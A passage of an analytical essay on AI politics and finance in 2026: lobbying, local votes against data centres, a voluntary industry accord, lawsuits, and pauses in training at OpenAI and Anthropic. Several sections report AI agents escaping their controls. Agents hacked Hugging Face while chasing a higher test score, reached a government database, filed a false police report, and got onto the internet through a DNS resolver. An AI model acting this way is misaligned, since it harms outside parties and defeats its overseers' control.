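The election figures leave out ordinary lobbying, and they can hide where money came from. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed the official filings for The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules. Sledge also found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on a candidate who will win anyway can't change the result, but it may earn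 goodwill.

### Towns that voted against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). In Ohio, ten cities and villages changed their charters to restrict large data centres, and several of the measures won more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

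Opposition was strong even in states with a lot of data centre construction. Georgia elected a governor who wants to pause new data centres, and Texas elected one who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Maine's incoming governor also favours a pause.

Local people seem to defend an investment only where they share the gains. Shale drilling won votes for the party that supported it, perhaps because local landowners shared the profits. Data centres can look more like a burden to the people who live near them. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's tax exemption for data centres is approaching $3.3 billion. Other reported concerns include electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject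 Projects*).

These results are weak evidence about support for a pause on training. Almost none of the reported reasons concerned the dangers of more capable models. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so 40 out of 41 doesn't reflect national opinion. Many of the towns were trying to keep data centres out, so they had no tax revenue from them to lose. A town whose schools already depended on that revenue would better test the effect of exposure.

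A builder that loses one town can also try the next. States could also overturn local limits, as some did with drilling bans.

### Voluntary promises and a lawsuit

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

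The Accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would each form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also set no limit on training. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the computing power, are not among the six companies.

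The Accord is therefore only weak evidence against the claim. The companies accepted more oversight while their commitments were growing, but hiring an auditor costs far less than leaving a data centre idle. If exposure blocks only expensive restraint, companies should still accept cheap measures like these. The Accord would be a harder test of the claim if it had legal force, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering.

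On 12 November, four nonprofit groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

Much of the groups' case rests on the companies' own warnings. Their complaint quotes Anthropic, which had told prospective shareholders two days earlier that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Anthropic published this warning because it needed investors' money, and doing so gave its opponents a statement they could use in court.

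The companies' commitments could help them in court, though, even if the judge had no financial interest in the industry. If the groups seek a temporary halt before trial, a California judge would normally weigh the likely harm to each side as well as the strength of the case, and Anthropic could point to the hundreds of billions of dollars it owes.

Competition law can also discourage companies from slowing down or pausing together, whether or not they have borrowed money. In September a group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

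| Measure | Latest position | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order against state AI laws | Signed in December 2025 | Federal agencies |
| Three-year override of state AI laws | Draft bill in June 2026 | Nobody |
| Local data-centre measures | 40 of 41 went against data centres | Mainly builders in those places |
| Pauses on building in Georgia and Maine | Incoming governors support them | Nobody yet |
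| White House Accord | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Six companies, by their own promise |
| Lawsuit to halt new models | No ruling by 13 November 2026 | Nobody unless a judge orders a halt |

### Competition with China

Trump's usual reason for wanting fast AI development is to keep the United States ahead of China. That race was already the theme of the administration's main AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), four months before Sacks warned of a recession. In the December 2025 order, Trump linked global AI dominance to companies being "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026).

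Chatham House, a British research institute, finds that people often answer calls for a slowdown with the hope that the winner of the race will gain an advantage no rival can match, and with fear of what happens to the loser. These motives do not depend on debt.

Officials may not state their real motives. One who wanted to protect investors might prefer to talk about China, and one worried about China might talk about jobs and growth because voters care about them. The timing of Sacks's statements fits the exposure explanation better, because his warning became stronger between November and May as the share of growth he attributed to AI rose from a half to three-quarters.

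European governments moved away from strict AI regulation even though Europe has few leading AI developers and its households own fewer shares. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for the most general AI models because they feared becoming less competitive. Britain's government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment. Both cases suggest that governments can give up restraint for money they hope to receive, as Amodei's version of the claim implies, as well as to protect money already invested.

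Lobbying may also have played a part. Chatham House puts the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels at $175 million in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. Since much of the industry is American, some of that lobbying may have come from companies with a financial stake in the AI boom.

To separate the effect of money on votes from that of the AI race, economists could copy the method of the shale studies. They could compare how members of Congress voted on AI before and after data centres came to their districts, using spare capacity on old power lines, for example, where the shale studies used geology. Members also have to disclose their shareholdings, so economists could separately test whether personal financial exposure affects their votes.

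Such a study needs votes that divided legislators. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is almost useless for it, because senators from states with a lot of AI investment voted the same way as those from states with very little.

### Incidents that raised the demand for limits

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their controls and hacked another company's platform. The advocacy groups suing to freeze new AI models also list an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Swenson (2026) writes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that such incidents increased fears of AI escaping human control.

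The incidents make the third prediction very hard to test. If they raised the chance of a new limit on AI by 20 percentage points while growing exposure lowered it by 10, limits would still become 10 points more likely. An observer who looked only at the trend would conclude that exposure had no effect. The Accord and the lawsuit both followed the July incident, so neither shows how much restraint there would have been with the same incidents and less investment.

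The new Congress may provide better evidence. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and many of them want to regulate AI. But Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Investors seem to have taken the possibility of new limits seriously. Smith links the election to a $2.5 trillion fall in the value of technology shares over the following days. Investors would have had less reason to sell if they had believed that the industry's money made it politically safe. The fall also gives opponents of regulation a new economic argument.

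## What happened when AI developers slowed down in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, and Anthropic delayed the start of a large training run. Both companies had promised their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, so these cases are the most direct evidence of whether such promises stop a developer from slowing down.

| Slowdown | Length | What stopped | Stated reason |
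|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Two weeks | Some training | Its AI agents had hacked another company |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | Initial training of its next model | To improve security and alignment |

### OpenAI's two pauses

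OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The pause began in late July and lasted two weeks, but OpenAI announced it only on 18 August. It covered some of the company's training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a second concern, early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, so the pause delayed its main new product by a few weeks at most.

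The second pause began after an agent escaped again. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. It found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models (Prokerala, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It resumed training on 1 October (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days, because the wider pause came after the first halt.

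OpenAI had selfish reasons to pause. Kahn reports that its agents had also attacked government websites in the United States and Australia and leaked private images from ChatGPT users. A company that cared only about profit might stop training for a few days to avoid more lawsuits and lost customers. The pauses therefore show that a developer with large commitments can still shut down a process that is already causing trouble. They are weaker evidence that a developer would pause to prevent a danger that has not yet appeared.

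OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. It had tightened its controls after the first pause, but an agent got past them within weeks. It made its second restart conditional on fixing the gap and testing the system further. It moved training into environments without internet access and used its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what these attacks uncovered, including ways to escape from virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The company published this document on 23 October and disclosed a flaw in widely used software the same day (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). It had resumed training three weeks earlier.

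OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company's third-quarter revenue and adjusted operating loss together imply spending of about $20.9 billion, which averages $2.5 billion over eleven days. That is a rough upper limit on the money wasted. The real waste was surely much smaller, because this spending includes the cost of serving customers, which a pause in research doesn't waste.

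OpenAI was also short of compute. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier that month the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using Astra so heavily. If OpenAI could switch its training chips to serving customers quickly enough, the pause may have brought in some revenue.

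### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the files that store what a model has learned, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect Claude models already in use.

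Anthropic also began moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of others indefinitely. These employees' pay is small compared with the cost of compute, but experienced AI researchers are scarce, so the transfers could slow the company for longer than the training delay does.

Idle computing would cost Anthropic at most a few percent of its cash. Amodei was more concerned about competition. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project estimates that the pause in training will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier,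 Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can use the time to find better training methods, then apply them when the run starts. Its compute also keeps growing, which helps a late starter catch up, as in Gan's model.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is considering Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland is considering when dangerous AI will exist. If so, Anthropic gives up as much as six weeks of its lead to delay dangerous AI by a few days. That is a poor trade, so a developer that wants to give the world more time has a reason to choose a different kind of slowdown.

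One alternative is a waiting period, during which a developer can't use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives the projected effects of both waiting periods, assuming that developers keep applying the rule as AI takes over more of its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
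|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. He also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and require an agreement with China.

Six weeks looks even shorter given how fast Anthropic has recently been improving its models. METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the old speed.

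Rich developers can evidently afford to stop some training for a few weeks when they choose the timing and keep selling their existing models. Neither company has yet had to obey a limit it disagreed with, and no pause has lasted months or covered the whole industry.

### How Anthropic's position changed as it grew

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay a dangerous model while it was ahead of its rivals, which let it continue once it had used up its lead. A month earlier, in the essay where he called AI a glittering prize, Amodei had described even substantially slowing the technology as "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going.

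The weaker promise depends on Anthropic's rivals, not its debts, because a developer with no debts would use up its lead just as quickly. Over the following months, Anthropic became more willing to slow down even though its financial stakes grew enormously.

| Time in 2026 | Anthropic's finances | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | Revenue had been running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 | Slowing is untenable, and the promise to pause becomes weaker |
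| June | A $965 billion valuation and revenue running at $47 billion a year | The world should have the option to slow or pause |
| September | On course for $65 billion in annual revenue and preparing to sell shares | Developers must slow the improvement of their models |
| November | $81 billion raised from selling shares, and commitments of about $900 billion | It delays its own training run |

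Anthropic made the June call in the same week that it filed confidentially to sell shares, having just raised $65 billion from private investors. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who expected the leading developers to keep needing capital and thought the stock market was well suited to providing it. Anthropic was asking for a way to slow down while raising money to continue scaling. Calling for the option required very little of Anthropic, because nobody could use it until governments and rivals had agreed on how it would work.

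In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

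Amodei also said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that researchers have plenty to study in current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly expects safety research to be most productive once the dangerous system exists.

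The September essay committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of development, and he said coordination would give them time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. That month, plaintiffs accused the companies of an illegal joint slowdown.

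In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its ability to measure its models' alignment might decline. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that warnings about business risks fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus made most of Anthropic's pacing conditional on what its rivals do. If so, investors had some notice that the company might slow down, but less reason to expect it to do so alone.

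A month later Anthropic slowed down alone, although Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". If growing financial commitments had been the main influence on Anthropic, it should have become less willing to slow down. But its models were also becoming more dangerous, and share sales had given it the cash to afford a delay. The history of one company can't rule out that it would have slowed down sooner or for longer with fewer bills to pay.

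### The employees' petition

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

Many of the signatories presumably own shares in their employers and could lose money in a slowdown. Their support is consistent with the Israeli experiment, in which people who received shares became more concerned about a danger to the whole economy. But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a lower share price. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also said that his company had helped write the petition, so its employees were not defying their employer by signing.

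OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training without waiting for their rivals. This contradicts the petition's claim that nobody can slow down alone, at least for delays of a few weeks. The claim may still be right about longer delays.

### Whether self-interest can produce restraint

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but argues that his commercial ambitions come first, since his worry did not lead him to delay selling shares. Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could change them whenever they got in its way.

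Karpf uses the outside evaluators as an example. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. If evaluators sit beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth as much, Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. He therefore wants the government to set and enforce the rules.

The November delay counts somewhat against Karpf, since Anthropic gave up part of its lead without a guarantee that rivals would do the same. But the company announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Pretraining had been due to start in November, and Amodei says only that the company decided on the delay "recently", so it is unclear whether Anthropic already planned the delay when investors bought $81 billion of its shares.

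Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice. Mowshowitz's description is fairer than Karpf's, because self-interest can support restraint when an accident would be expensive or when caution attracts staff and customers. Karpf's argument is stronger for a pause long enough to threaten a company's revenue, because the company would have little commercial reason to choose one.

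### Share prices in September and November

Shares in chipmakers and data-centre companies fell on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's first essay. On 30 November, when Anthropic announced its own delay, its shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. Investors may have thought that a slowdown would hurt suppliers but help developers. That would make sense for a shared slowdown, which hurts suppliers more and developers less than a slowdown by one company.

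But in September Amodei was calling for an industry-wide slowdown, possibly lasting a year or more, while in November Anthropic was delaying one training run and would still pay for all the compute it had ordered. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September call. In November, Anthropic's suppliers had little to fear from the delay, and their shares rose too. Broadcom gained 3.8%, Nvidia 1.4%, and an index of chip companies 2.7%, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in September, so nobody can compare how its price and its suppliers' prices reacted to the call for an industry-wide slowdown.

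Other news probably explains much of Anthropic's rise. Reuters reported that the company had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Cloudflare's shares rose 11.9% and those of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, rose 10.1%, which a delay in training an AI model would not explain. Some experts thought rumours of the discovery were exaggerated, but investors who believed the rumours had reason to think Anthropic's models were more valuable. The week before, Anthropic's shares had also fallen below their initial price of $83, which may have attracted people looking for a bargain.

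Anthropic's total value rose by $190 billion that day, to $1.42 trillion. If investors had expected the delay to cost the company $10 billion, several times the likely cost of idle chips, that would have lowered the share price by only 0.8%, too little to notice on such a day. So we can't tell from the rise whether investors thought the delay was slightly harmful to the company or good for it, but the rise does suggest that they didn't expect it to be disastrous.

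The fall in September is just as hard to interpret. Reports that Altman had discussed a joint pause with his staff appeared on the Friday before Amodei's essay, so some investors may already have sold. News of OpenAI's compute shortage, which came out the same day, should have supported chip shares because it was a sign of strong demand. Shares fell on Monday, as one would expect if suppliers lose from a shared slowdown, but one day's trading can't show how much they would lose.

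January may provide better evidence of what investors think of a delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it does so on a quieter day, the change in its share price will be easier to interpret. Extending the delay would also be harder for the company than deciding on the first six weeks, because its rivals would have had more time to catch up.
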